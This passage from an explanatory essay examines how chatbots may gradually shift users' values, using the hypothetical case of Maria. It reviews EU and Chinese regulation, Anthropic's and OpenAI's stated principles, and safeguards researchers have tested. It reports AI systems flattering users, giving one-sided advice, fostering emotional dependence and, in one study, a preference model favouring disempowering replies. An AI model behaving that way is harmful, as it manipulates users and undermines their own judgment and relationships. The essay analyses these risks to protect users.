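The law applies only when a decision has been distorted, but a person's values can change while each decision remains well informed. Maria still knows what a missed Sunday means to her mother, but she cares less about it than she did. Causation is also difficult to show. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that there must be a plausible or reasonably likely link between the technique and the distortion. When values change slowly, the best evidence would come from comparing large groups of users, not from one person's chat history. Such evidence might be relevant because the Act mentions distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons".

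The endorsement problem also applies to harm, because a user whose values have changed may not think she has been harmed. The law partly addresses this by counting harm to other people and by letting anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to the authorities. Maria's parents could therefore complain, though they would have to show much more than that their daughter visits less.

Critics have found the bans too weak in other ways. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls "significant harm" ambiguous, and *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) proposes revising both parts of the article to strengthen its protection. The final text is broader than the draft that Franklin and colleagues quoted in 2022, which covered only subliminal techniques. But without a good test of legitimacy, extending the ban to slow value change could also prohibit educational software and therapy apps,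 which people often use because they want to change.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has a rule that comes closer to Maria's case. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. As Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, they cover AI services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers must not:

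- cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, and damage their real relationships;
- use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests;
- design services to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology.

Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must remind her that the content comes from AI and display her usage time after every two consecutive hours of use. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

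Unlike the EU's ban, these measures refer directly to relationships and to excessive agreement with the user. If Maria's chatbot were a companion app, a regulator could plausibly object to it. But the measures exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that don't offer ongoing emotional interaction. People also ask general assistants for personal advice, and it isn't clear when evenings of such advice become ongoing emotional interaction. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

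Protecting users' independence is only one aim of the measures. They also ban content that violates the "socialist core values", and *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, lists national security among their purposes. They limit a company's power to shape its users but preserve the state's power to decide which values a chatbot may express. Separate measures from March 2026 require ethics reviews of AI activities that may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review.

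### What developers have promised

Developers have made commitments that go further than the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, directs Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution permits reliance on Claude if users would endorse it on reflection. The objection to Maria's endorsement applies here too, because relying on Claude might affect how users reflect on that reliance.

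OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Guidance that OpenAI added in late 2025 also tells models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

Maria's chatbot would fall short of both documents because it repeatedly gave her one side of a family dispute. But a chatbot can be one-sided even if no one intends it to be. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the hidden prompt told chatbots not to advocate any value, yet people's priorities still shifted for a few minutes. Other parts of training can also work against stated principles. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data, but that human feedback still plays a central role and can reward flattery.

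### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The simplest safeguard is to measure what people value before and after they use a system. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a chatbot, ask both groups about their values every few months, and check whether their values diverged. Rahman and colleagues showed that a questionnaire can detect a short-term shift, but the longer chatbot trials didn't measure values as a main outcome, so they don't show how well this would work over months.

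Kanwal and Tran cite decision research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so measuring values can influence them. If both groups answer the same questions, comparing them should still be fairly sound. Privacy is a bigger worry, because a company that knows what each user values could use that knowledge to persuade them. An outside auditor could hold the answers and report only group results.

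Measuring a shift doesn't prevent it, so researchers have also proposed changing what models learn from. Denton and colleagues want developers to train models on people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate satisfaction. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains while the doctors' expertise gradually eroded. That study concerned skills, but advice could follow the same pattern. Maria might welcome each supportive reply and miss her parents years later.

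In practice, a developer might ask Maria after three months whether some advice had helped, and train the model on her answer. This would catch advice she came to regret, but it would miss advice she didn't regret only because it had changed her values.

Existing training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred replies with more potential to disempower the user. Carroll and colleagues proposed directly penalising preference change, which worked well, but only on simulated users.

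A third approach is to help people state their own values. On the scale Sharma and colleagues use to rate conversations, the safest replies help users clarify their values and offer several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Before giving advice, a chatbot could ask Maria what she wants her relationship with her parents to be like in five years. It could save her answer, let her revise it, and point out when a plan conflicts with it.

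This could help, but asking people to write about a value may also strengthen it. In the study by Arieli and colleagues, students came to value benevolence more after reflecting on it and writing in its favour. A saved answer could also end up holding Maria to what she valued in the past.

The best evidence is for more modest changes. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their social lives at the end than people with a sycophantic one, so removing flattery may protect how people see their relationships. Warning people about bias did not protect those using slanted autocomplete. To test whether stating values helps, researchers could randomly assign people to write down their values before asking for advice, after reading it, or not at all, and compare how their priorities had changed a month later.
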